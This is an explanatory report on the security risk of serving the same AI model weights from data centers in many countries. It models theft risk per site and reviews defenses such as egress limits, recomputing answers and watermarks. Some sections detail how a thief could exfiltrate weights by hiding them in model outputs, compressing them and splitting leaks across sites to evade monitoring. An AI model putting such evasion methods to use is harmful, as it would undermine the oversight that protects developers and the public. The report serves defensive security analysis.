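# Security risks of serving the same AI model weights from several countries

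## How one model comes to run in several countries

Companies that develop large AI models mostly keep them secret and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests to a data center, which runs the model and sends back only the answers. The largest developers now use many data centers in a growing number of countries, often run by other companies. Each data center that answers requests needs its own copy of the model. Anyone who steals one copy has the whole model, and a copy abroad is within reach of a foreign government and foreign staff. How much danger spreading copies across borders adds, beyond what a developer would face anyway, depends on what is kept in each country.

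A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, described them as "massive matrices", or large grids of numbers. The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up, so a trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. RAND (2024), a US research organization, put frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. A file that large is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it is easy to carry, since a few terabytes fit on a drive the size of a wallet.

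Nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing this file. RAND cited figures, now old, of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (pieces of words) with a finished model. Someone who steals the weights still needs chips and knowledge of how the network fits together, though RAND thinks a thief might infer the latter from the weights. The thief can then run the model without monitoring and, as Thiergart notes, remove its safety training.

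### From request to answer

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A user's text first goes to an endpoint, the network address through which customers reach the model. Software there checks the account and sends the text to a group of machines with spare capacity. The machines split the text into tokens, about four for every three words. Their chips, which already hold the weights in memory, use a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Smaller AI systems called safeguard classifiers may check the input or output and block dangerous requests.

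The chips that run a model use its weights for every token, and fetching them from another continent each time would be far too slow. Each serving site (a data center that answers requests) therefore holds a complete copy, and a busy site holds many, one for each group of chips. Answering a request does not change or move the weights. The user receives only text, usually a few kilobytes.

Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud company AWS sells access to other developers' models, can run a request at many sites. One of its models is Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers can call it from 33 commercial Regions (AWS's name for its clusters of data centers) on six continents. A customer calling it from the Cape Town Region, for example, has to use the model's "global" profile, a routing label that lets the request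 run in Regions around the world. Cape Town is then the source Region, where the request enters, and Bedrock picks a destination Region, where the chips process it. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* explains that a global profile's destinations include every commercial Region, even ones the customer never switched on. AWS chooses among them based on capacity and performance at that moment. The prompt and answer cross AWS's own network in encrypted form, and AWS records the destination's name in a log in Cape Town. AWS may also keep the prompt and answer in the destination Region to look for abuse.

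The 33 listed Regions are places where a request can start, and a Region can be listed without holding the weights, so the list doesn't show how many copies exist. When the earlier Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, AWS named just two Regions, in Virginia and Stockholm. A profile's label can also be misleading, since the "US" profile of Fable 5.1 lets a request from Calgary run in Calgary, on a copy in Canada. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared how four large vendors track and restrict where inference happens, and found that their records show where a service admitted and routed a request but don't prove which hardware ran it. Such records may be enough for a customer who has to meet a privacy rule, but they are weak evidence of where the weights are.

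Lower prices encourage customers to use the worldwide pool. AWS charges about 10% less for global routing than for routing within one geography. Anthropic's own service routes globally by default and charges 1.1 times the standard rate for inference that stays in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Google Cloud, which also serves Claude, recommends its global endpoints for "maximum capacity and lowest cost."

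### Who holds the copies

Anthropic only recently began serving its models from several countries. An early version of its help page *Where are your servers located?* stated that the company trained and hosted its models only on US servers. Anthropic later emailed customers that, from August 19, 2025, it would also process data in Europe, Asia and Australia "to improve reliability" unless they opted out. A user posted the email in *Anthropic Data Locality*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor. The current help page states that Anthropic routes traffic to select countries in all of those regions, using several companies' clouds, but stores data in the US.

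OpenAI publishes a list of the firms that process its customers' data. In July 2026, it listed Microsoft as a cloud infrastructure provider in 23 countries, and CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras in some of the same ones. Together, the six firms cover 25 countries. That is an upper limit on the number of foreign countries where those clouds run OpenAI's models, since a firm can store or pass on a customer's text without having the weights.

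So the developer is rarely the only party with a copy of the model on its machines. Even within one cloud, different companies can operate the service. AWS (2026) offers Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, which keeps customers' data within AWS's infrastructure, and also through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. The two differ for customers mostly in features and billing, but the choice also affects security because it determines whose staff administer the system and whose monitoring raises alerts.

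Sometimes a national operator is also involved. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the "sovereign" clouds that US companies sell to governments that want more control over their computing. The US company still runs some of these clouds itself, with added technical controls, while a local firm operates others. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the Emirati company G42 among the partners. Google went further and announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centers, including on machines with no outside connection (Sambi, 2026).

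A company that operates a data center does not necessarily have access to the model weights stored there. OpenAI states that nobody gains access to its models without its direct approval. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing, as protection for weights on a customer's premises. It is harder to say how well such protections work against someone with physical access to the machine.

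### Why developers serve from abroad

Running a model close to its users can shorten the wait for a response. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives this as a reason to place inference near users, along with lower bandwidth costs. Training doesn't need to be near users. The shorter wait presumably matters more to someone talking with a voice assistant than to someone whose software agent will be busy for an hour.

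Developers also run models in several countries because the law requires some customers, including banks and public bodies, to keep data inside a country or region. A developer that cannot offer this loses their business. OpenAI began offering data storage in Europe in February 2025 and added the option of running inference on chips in the US or Europe in January 2026, according to updates to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

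A shortage of places to put the chips also pushes the work abroad. Large AI data centers can need gigawatts of power, and Brookings describes years-long waits for grid connections in parts of the US, local opposition, and counties that have stopped new construction. Gulf states offer cheap energy, easy permits and their own capital. Brookings also points out that the US still connects new sites to power faster than almost any other country, so this pressure, though real, doesn't prove that the work has to go abroad.

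Finally, more sites make a service harder to knock out. AWS presents cross-region routing as a way to absorb sudden bursts of traffic, but it can also keep a service running after the loss of a data center. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. A service with copies of the model in other regions can send its requests to those sites if they have spare chips. The strikes are also a reason to be cautious about building in the Middle East.

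### Weights, users and law

A model's weights can be in one country, its user in another, and its operator bound by the law of a third. People who discuss "hosting AI abroad" tend to conflate the location of the weights, the location of the user, and the law that applies to the operator.

Selling access to a model in a country and placing a copy of its weights there are separate decisions. A company in Nairobi can set Anthropic's service to US-only inference, so its questions are sent to the United States and no weights need to be kept abroad. A user in Ohio on the default setting, meanwhile, may get an answer from a site in Europe.

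The phrase "data residency" can be confusing here because it usually refers to the customer's text, not the model. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions where eligible customers can have their content stored, but only three (the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates) where OpenAI also guarantees that inference runs on local chips. A business in India can therefore have its conversations stored in India while the model runs elsewhere. In the Emirates, the guarantee covers two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI does not explain why. The reason could be security, since OpenAI said in its statement on security for international partnerships that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". A shortage of local chips could also explain it.

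A US developer with a site in Frankfurt is subject to the laws of both Germany, the host state, and the United States, its home state. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, a tacit admission that hosting in Europe does not put them beyond American reach. The host state also has power over whatever is on its territory, and Brookings warns that even a close ally's laws may not match US interests. Ansari, citing Hawkins and colleagues, adds that the nationality of the chipmaker matters too, since its government may control the chips' export.

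### Theft, tampering and outage

An extra copy does not have one effect on security. It has at least three, and they point in different directions.

An attacker needs to steal only one copy of the weights, and the developer cannot undo the theft. Attackers can therefore look for the least secure site, and RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding "additional (less secure) copies". How much each new site raises the risk of theft depends on whether its weaknesses are unique to it or shared by all the sites.

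Tampering means changing the weights, or the software around them, so that the model misbehaves. If an attacker does this at one site, it harms the people whose requests that site answers, and the developer can compare the altered copy with intact copies elsewhere. With global routing, the group of people affected can change from day to day, since requests from Cape Town might go to the altered site today and a different one tomorrow. An attacker who tampers with the master copy before the developer distributes it harms users at every site.

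Outage is the case where other copies help. If one site burns down, the rest can carry on.

Most thinking about weight security concerns theft, and so does the standard framework, which comes from RAND. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then defined five security levels, each describing the protection needed against the matching class.

| Level | Attackers that the system should be able to stop |
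|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state-level hacking organizations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

These security levels are points on a continuum. They rest largely on the judgment of 32 experts, who agreed less about the strongest attackers than about the weak ones. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with some still well below. Since a thief needs only one copy of the weights, it makes sense to rate a developer by its worst-protected site.

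In its scale, RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state stealing weights in secret. It warned that protection is much harder for organizations in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic cyber or physical operations. A developer that reaches SL4 at home could therefore install the same locks and cameras in such a country and be less secure there.

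### When a risk is distinct

Many of the problems that can occur at a foreign serving site would also occur if the model were served from only one country. A risk is specific to serving from several countries only if serving the same users from one country would reduce it.

A risk comes from serving a model from several countries only if serving the same users from one country would reduce it. The same demand needs about as many chips wherever they are, so the alternative to ten sites in ten countries is probably ten sites at home, with just as many copies of the weights, rather than one heavily guarded site. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, fails this test because it needs only access to answers and works as well against a model in Virginia. A corrupt engineer at headquarters who can reach the master copy fails it too. A host state's power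 to seize the machines on its territory passes, because without a site there it has no machines to seize. Serving everyone from one country can also make some outages worse, such as those caused by a national blackout.

A poorly guarded site abroad counts as a distinct risk if the developer would otherwise have put those chips somewhere better guarded at home. If power at home is short and the realistic alternative was rented space in a crowded facility there, the foreign site might even be safer.

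## How each added site changes the chance of theft

Each added site brings its own possible causes of theft, such as a bribed technician in its server hall. Shared causes, such as a corrupt engineer at headquarters, exist however many sites the developer runs.

### A simple model

Let s be the chance that a shared cause leads to theft in a given year, and let q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ be the chances of theft through the particular weaknesses of each of n sites. Suppose for now that these are all independent, meaning that one theft makes the others neither more nor less likely. The weights stay secret only if every one of these causes fails to produce a theft. The chance of that is a product, and the yearly chance of theft is what remains:

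1 − (1 − s)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

This table uses invented figures to show how the formula behaves. An ordinary site has a q of 0.5%, and a weak site has a q of 5%.

| Sites | Chance of theft if s = 2% | Chance of theft if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary site | 2.49% | 10.45% |
| Eight ordinary sites | 5.85% | 13.54% |
| Eight ordinary sites and one weak one | 10.56% | 17.86% |

When the shared risk s is 2%, going from one site to eight more than doubles the chance of theft. Adding the weak ninth site then raises it by 4.7 percentage points, more than the previous seven additions combined. An ordinary ninth site would add less than half a point. When s is 10%, going from one site to eight raises the chance of theft by less than a third. The number of sites therefore matters less than how weak the weakest site is and how much of the risk is shared.

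The risk added by serving from abroad should be measured against having the same number of sites at home. Suppose a developer has eight sites at home and moves one to a country where its q is 1.5% instead of 0.5%. The yearly chance of theft rises from 5.85% to 6.80%, entirely because of that site's higher q.

### Which attacks multiply with sites

RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights and grouped them into nine categories. Its descriptions allow a rough sorting into shared and site-specific causes, although RAND did not divide them that way.

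| RAND's category | Methods | Shared or site-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Shared if all sites run the same software; site-specific if one is late with updates |
| Compromising existing credentials, such as passwords and keys | 4 | Shared for the developer's accounts; site-specific for local operators' accounts |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Shared if one system controls access everywhere |
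| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Mostly site-specific: wrong settings, neglected copies, emergency logins |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Mostly shared: they use common AI software or work through any endpoint |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Mostly site-specific: wiretaps, signals leaking from hardware |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Site-specific, apart from attacks on staff laptops elsewhere |
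| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Shared for chips and code; site-specific for a building's contractors |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | Shared at the developer; site-specific at the host |

An attack that exploits a weakness specific to one site can cause damage beyond that site's copy of the weights. In one of RAND's examples, thieves broke into a company that serviced heating and air conditioning for the retailer Target, then used its access to reach Target's network and the financial data of 110 million customers. Attackers could similarly go through a contractor at one serving site to reach the developer's central systems if the site's machines hold keys to those systems.

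Physical access has the most entries in RAND's list, but the number of methods in a category is weak evidence of how often they would work. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, wiretaps and leaking signals, supply chains, and human intelligence. Those four categories contain most of the site-specific causes, which suggests that q is harder to estimate than s.

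### What RAND advises about copies

In most of RAND's examples of "additional (less secure) copies", the copies were poorly guarded. Attackers got into backups of Uber's user data in a less secure part of its systems, and a thief took a US government employee's laptop holding records on 17.5 million veterans and military personnel. A serving site differs because the developer knows it exists and has chosen to put the weights there. But RAND also warns that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security, and that applies to known copies too.

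At SL2, RAND recommends that developers gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems and search their networks for stray copies. At SL3, the weights should be in "a small number of centrally managed locations", on machines that the developer doesn't share with other organizations. Weights kept in a cloud should be on a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS's GovCloud, rather than on standard AWS. Each time a developer sets up a copy in a new data center, several people must approve it, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people should be able to make copies.

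RAND gives no figure for "small", so a developer that centrally manages thirty sites could argue that it complies. Most of these measures would reduce risk even if the number of sites stayed the same. Approval rules and the cap on how many people can make copies mainly lower s, while dedicated machines lower each site's q.

RAND's 2026 guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends that developers encrypt deployed weights, restrict access to them, and keep them on secure servers. Its full list of controls also includes a central inventory of models in use, guards and badges, regular patching, and the separation of systems that process weights from all other systems. None of these controls limits the number of sites. The guide also recommends regular backups of the weights, which create more copies, though a backup that isn't used for serving can stay offline and is presumably easier to guard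 than a serving copy.

### Does the developer's own side dominate?

One objection is that another site hardly matters, because the developer's own staff and central systems are a much bigger danger than any serving site. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Thiergart mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer in that position would probably reduce the risk of theft more by removing the weights from those machines than by closing a serving site.

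The objection is weaker, though, as a claim about how much risk a new site adds. In the invented example, raising s from 2% to 10% makes the seven extra sites look less important, but they still add 3.1 percentage points, down from 3.4. A new site adds its own q times the chance that the weights would otherwise have stayed safe, and that chance is still large when s is 10%. The new site adds little only if q is low or theft is already nearly certain. A high s is still a good reason to fix the center first.

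People argued publicly in November 2025 about how low q is at commercial cloud sites. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies whose data centers it uses. He inferred from the regions where customers could use Claude that its weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. That inference is shaky, but his argument requires only one badly protected copy. He thought that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights fairly easily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published safety commitments, had promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams".

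Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same security standard in every cloud it used. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover the scenario because it excluded "sophisticated insiders", and he counted people at the cloud companies with authorized access as insiders. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

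Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about how many people that exclusion covers. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 on Anthropic's reading, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. Much of the gap depends on whether one counts only people with permission to handle the weights or everyone who can get to the machines. Karnofsky guessed that people in the wider group would find it quite difficult to take the weights out. If he is right, q can be low even at a site with a large staff. The public exchange didn't settle this because Anthropic would not discuss its arrangements with particular partners. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later version of the policy still commits the company to at least the same level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological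 weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Habryka's scenario also doesn't fit neatly into either s or q, because a senior executive at a cloud company may be able to reach every site the company runs but none of its competitors' sites. The model needs another factor for each cloud company. Suppose that two companies host the eight ordinary sites, that each company adds a 1% chance of theft by its senior executives, and that s is 2%. The yearly total is then 7.73%. A ninth site raises it to 8.19% if one of the same companies hosts it, and to 9.11% if a third company does, which is three times the increase.

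The first site in a country also exposes the weights to that state's power over its territory, while a second site in the same country probably adds much less risk. Counting cloud companies and host states may therefore be more useful for estimating the chance of theft than counting data centers.

### When one attack reaches many sites

The formula assumes that sites fail independently, but one developer's sites probably run much of the same software. RAND notes that well-resourced attackers look for flaws in widely used software because they can reuse them in many operations with little extra effort. The WannaCry malware, for example, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

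A flaw that lets an attacker into every site should be counted once, in s, because counting it separately at each site overstates the risk. If the 0.5% at each of eight sites came entirely from one common flaw, the chance of theft through the sites would be 0.5%, while the formula would give 3.93%. However the sites are linked, the true figure must lie between the largest q and the sum of all of them, here 0.5% and 4%. Assuming independence gives an answer near the top of that range, so with values of q this small it can greatly overstate the risk but can only slightly understate it.

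That is only true if the values of q are right, and they depend on what attackers decide to do. Suppose there is a single serious attacker, who can make one attempt a year. Only the weakest site then affects the total, however many ordinary sites there are. With eight ordinary sites, the attacker has a 0.5% chance at whichever one they try, so the total is 2.49%, the same as with one site. If the developer adds the weak site and the attacker finds it, the total rises to 6.90%.

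If an attacker can try every site, the original formula applies again, or the risk is higher than the formula gives, because a failed attempt can teach the attacker about defenses that other sites share. A failed attempt can also warn the developer, who can then protect the remaining sites. RAND points out that using a secret software flaw risks exposing it. The most capable states already have the tools and staff, so another attempt takes little extra effort. They are probably closer to the attacker who tries every site, while criminals with one good opportunity are closer to the attacker who tries once.

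### The evidence for any value of q

Nobody has published a measured value of q for a serving site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. RAND does count at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta and Mistral. Both began with copies the developer had given to outsiders, so they are evidence about the danger of sharing copies, with little bearing on break-ins at data centers.

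A record with no known thefts is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose developers had run 200 sites for a year each without a theft. Even if q were 1.5%, three times the figure for an ordinary site in the invented example, there would be about a one in twenty chance of such a record. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice and report any theft. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, points out that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023.

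Drawing on input from 21 security experts, IAPS expects AI data centers outside the West to be "especially vulnerable to attacks". It gives no probability, and it notes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers, which makes sites hard to compare. Brookings argues that the risk varies with a site's operator, the work it does and its host country, but leaves estimates of likelihood to later papers.

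The numbers that do exist mostly measure something else:

- RAND scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for feasibility, but for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as successful if it merely brought the thief closer to the weights.
- *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) both start from a server that the attacker already controls. They study whether the attacker can then get the weights out over the network, which is only the second half of q.
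- AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, defines its lowest level of weight security as a 95% chance of resisting an attempt by amateurs. This is a definition, not a measurement. Even at that level, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 40% of the time.
- Habryka guessed at a 6% chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights in this way within a year. That is a guess about an attempt, not about its success.
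- On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the "swarm" in a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had taken OpenAI weights. The question concerns one incident, not the yearly risk at a serving site.

Evidence is better on how low a developer could push q if it accepted the drawbacks. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 sites that developers could build now with proven technology, including links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Such sites would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer could perhaps protect a few copies this way, but it would struggle to use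 dozens of such sites for a public service whose models change every few months.

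## Copying weights out over a site's network

An intruder who takes over a server that runs a model still has to get a usable copy of the weights to a machine outside the site. Unless someone can carry the copy out on a drive, it has to go over the site's network and past its monitoring. The size of the file helps the defender, because a terabyte of weights takes much longer to send than a stolen list of passwords, which can be sent in a second.

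### The defender's arithmetic

The time needed to copy the weights out is:

time = file size / (compression factor × usable outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The usable outgoing rate is the part of the site's outgoing traffic that the thief can fill with stolen data without setting off an alarm. A developer can lower that rate by inspecting outgoing data or by setting an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time.

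In a hypothetical example, a site holds a 1 TB model and sends out about a thousand 4 KB answers a second, or about 4 MB a second in total.

| Situation | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| The thief can use all the output | 2.9 days |
| The thief can use 1% of it | 289 days |
| 1%, with 16-fold compression | 18 days |
| The same at eight such sites, each leaking a different eighth | 2.3 days |

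A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice and the weights more time to go out of date. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes leaks too fast for anyone to stop, leaks over days or weeks that a security team might catch, and leaks so slow that the thief may end up with an obsolete model. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a theft that takes 289 days is probably not worth a competitor's trouble. The delay offers less protection against someone who wants help making a weapon, because a model that can provide that help can still do so after its successor comes out.

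### One limit per site, or one for all copies

The thief has to break into all eight sites to cut the time to 2.3 days. That is most plausible when the sites share a weakness, such as a flaw in software they all use. A thief can also split the copying among servers in one building. In the study's example, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights.

Together, the eight sites in the table send out eight times as much text as one site. If they split the original 4 MB a second instead, an intruder with access to all eight would still need 18 days to copy the weights out, and an intruder with access to only one would need 145 days. Spreading the same traffic over more sites therefore doesn't speed up a theft, and it slows down a thief who can reach only one site.

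If a developer limits unexplained outbound traffic separately at each site, a thief can copy the weights faster by taking a different part from each one. Suppose each site's limit is low enough that stealing the weights through that site alone would take 18 days. Using eight sites at once would cut this to 2.3 days, and using thirty would cut it to about 14 hours. To keep the full 18 days, all the sites that hold the same weights have to share one allowance, and someone has to add up the traffic leaving them. This is fairly easy when one company runs every site, but when three cloud companies run them, the developer has to get comparable counts from all three.

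Splitting the theft across several sites doesn't necessarily make the thief more likely to escape notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, so the thief escapes notice with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, where T is the number of days. If each site has an independent chance p, stealing from eight sites at once for an eighth of the time gives the same odds as stealing from one site for the whole time. But the defender has less time to respond after the first alarm. The paper sets p at 0.1%, so a thief who needs 18 days escapes notice 98% of the time. It also assumes that p stays the same however much data the thief sends each day, which favors a thief who sends it quickly.

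### How small a thief can make the file

The compression factor of 16 in the example comes from the same study, which models a theft from a service like the one that ran GPT-4. The thief controls the server but has no physical access, and the defender checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal output, so the thief has to hide the data in answers to accounts under the thief's control. The study assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, 200,000 such accounts, and room for stolen data in a tenth of what they receive. Its formula then gives these times:

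| What each account receives in a day | Full-size file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output a site sends affects how much egress it needs even more than compression does. A site that sends only text can work under a far lower egress limit than one that also sends video, so a developer might choose not to produce voice and video at the sites it trusts least. The study suggests producing such media on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights only need to send text.

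Developers also compress their models, but the result has to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. The study tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, by cutting its weights to 1.15 bits each. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The study calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

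The results for larger models are less clear. A version of Qwen2 with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, on a test where guessing scores about 25%. The repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so a thief who used more might get a better result. The study also suggests that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, because larger models seem easier to compress. The evidence for this is how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and the study did not fully test whether that model still worked.

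How much a thief can compress the weights also depends on their starting precision, and developers often serve models at half or a quarter of the original precision. If the 1 TB file in the invented example holds a trillion weights at 8 bits each, cutting them to 1.15 bits each compresses the file only 7-fold, and the theft takes about 42 days instead of 18.

The study tested three defenses that alter the weights themselves:

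- Extra training to make the weights harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
- A "moving target" defense rearranges the weights at intervals without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief could undo this cheaply for a single layer of the network, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
- A forensic watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that can record which data center held the copy and when. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short run of further training.

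The study favors the watermark, which is also the most useful of the three for a developer with many sites. If every site's copy carries its own mark, the developer can tell which site stolen weights came from. This helps only after the theft, and only if the developer can examine the stolen copy, which a government running the model in secret would be very unlikely to allow. The study didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and heavy compression presumably changes the weights much more than a little extra training does.

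### Checking answers by recomputing them

A developer can also reduce the share of the output that a thief can use by rerunning prompts and comparing the answers. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the developer can record. Rerunning a prompt with the same weights and seed should give nearly the same answer. If a hijacked server changes its answers to carry stolen data, they will no longer match the rerun.

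*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a defense in which a trusted log records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated machine recomputes a random selection of the answers. The study tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Once the seed was fixed, only one token was plausible in about 98% of positions. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice between plausible tokens at the remaining positions.

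For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity available for stolen data. This is an upper limit on what a thief could send without being flagged, not a measured detection rate, and real leaks would probably be smaller, according to the study. The study estimates that the check would slow a theft at least 200-fold. At a site that sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

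The 200-fold slowdown is relative to having no defense, when the thief can use the entire output. If the thief was already using only a tenth of it, as in the compression study, the check would make the theft perhaps tens of times slower. In the invented example, where the thief uses only 1%, the slowdown would be smaller still.

The study's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. For an honest answer of 500 tokens, the first rate would mean about five false alarms per answer, and the second about one in every twenty answers. A security team could handle either rate by looking for patterns across many answers, but at the higher rate it could hardly withhold every answer with a flagged token.

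Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the machine can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token, which is typically three to five times as efficient. The developer can also check only a random sample. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But a check made after an answer has been sent can only alert the developer. To stop the data from leaving, the developer has to hold each answer until it passes, which makes the user wait.

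These checks depend on an accurate log, a secure checking machine, and a thief who can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the machine will check. These conditions are harder to meet when another company runs the site. The checking machine also needs the customer's text and its own copy of the weights. If a contract requires the text to stay in Europe, the machine probably has to be there too, which adds another copy of the weights abroad. That copy should be easier to protect from theft over the network, since the machine needs to send out little more than the results of its checks.

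### Different chips give different answers

Recomputation works best when both machines do arithmetic in exactly the same way. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. A calculator that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it adds from the left, but 1,010 if it adds the fours first. In a language model these differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

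The order of the sums depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment in the answer-checking study, OpenAI's 4o-mini answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in those answers, only one next token appeared. For a small Llama model on a machine that the researchers controlled, the figure was 99.8%.

A developer can remove much of this noise by using special software on identical hardware. But *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable inference, notes that even successive generations of graphics chips round slightly differently, so exact repetition requires a single type of chip. That requirement is hard to meet for a developer that rents whatever chips its cloud partners have in each region.

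*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how much mixed hardware affects detection. Its method tolerates small differences by learning what honest servers normally produce, and more than 98% of tokens still matched. When the researchers pooled honest results from two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the newer H200, they could still detect serious changes, such as a wrong seed or a model running at much lower precision. But with Qwen3-30B-A3B, they had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness setting, because the two chips' honest answers differed too much. Detection was much better with H200s on both sides.

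A developer that uses one tolerance for all its regions therefore has to make it loose enough for the most unusual chips, which lets a thief copy out more data undetected in every region. Setting a separate tolerance for each kind of chip would avoid this, but the developer would need a matching checking machine for each kind, and each machine would need its own copy of the weights.

### Limits in use, and what they cost

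Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after breaking into a large part of its systems. It gave no figure for the limits, but said that introducing them had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

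The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the egress limits experimental and describes them as a step toward possibly keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. ASL-3 did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, as Karnofsky noted, or governments that specifically target the company. The report also requires partner companies to have equivalent security. Its examples include audit logs and protection against insiders but not egress limits, so it is unclear from the report whether the limits apply at partners' sites.

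By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic so that later alterations can be detected, and this signing had already caught one harmless fault. The company planned to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future", though in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

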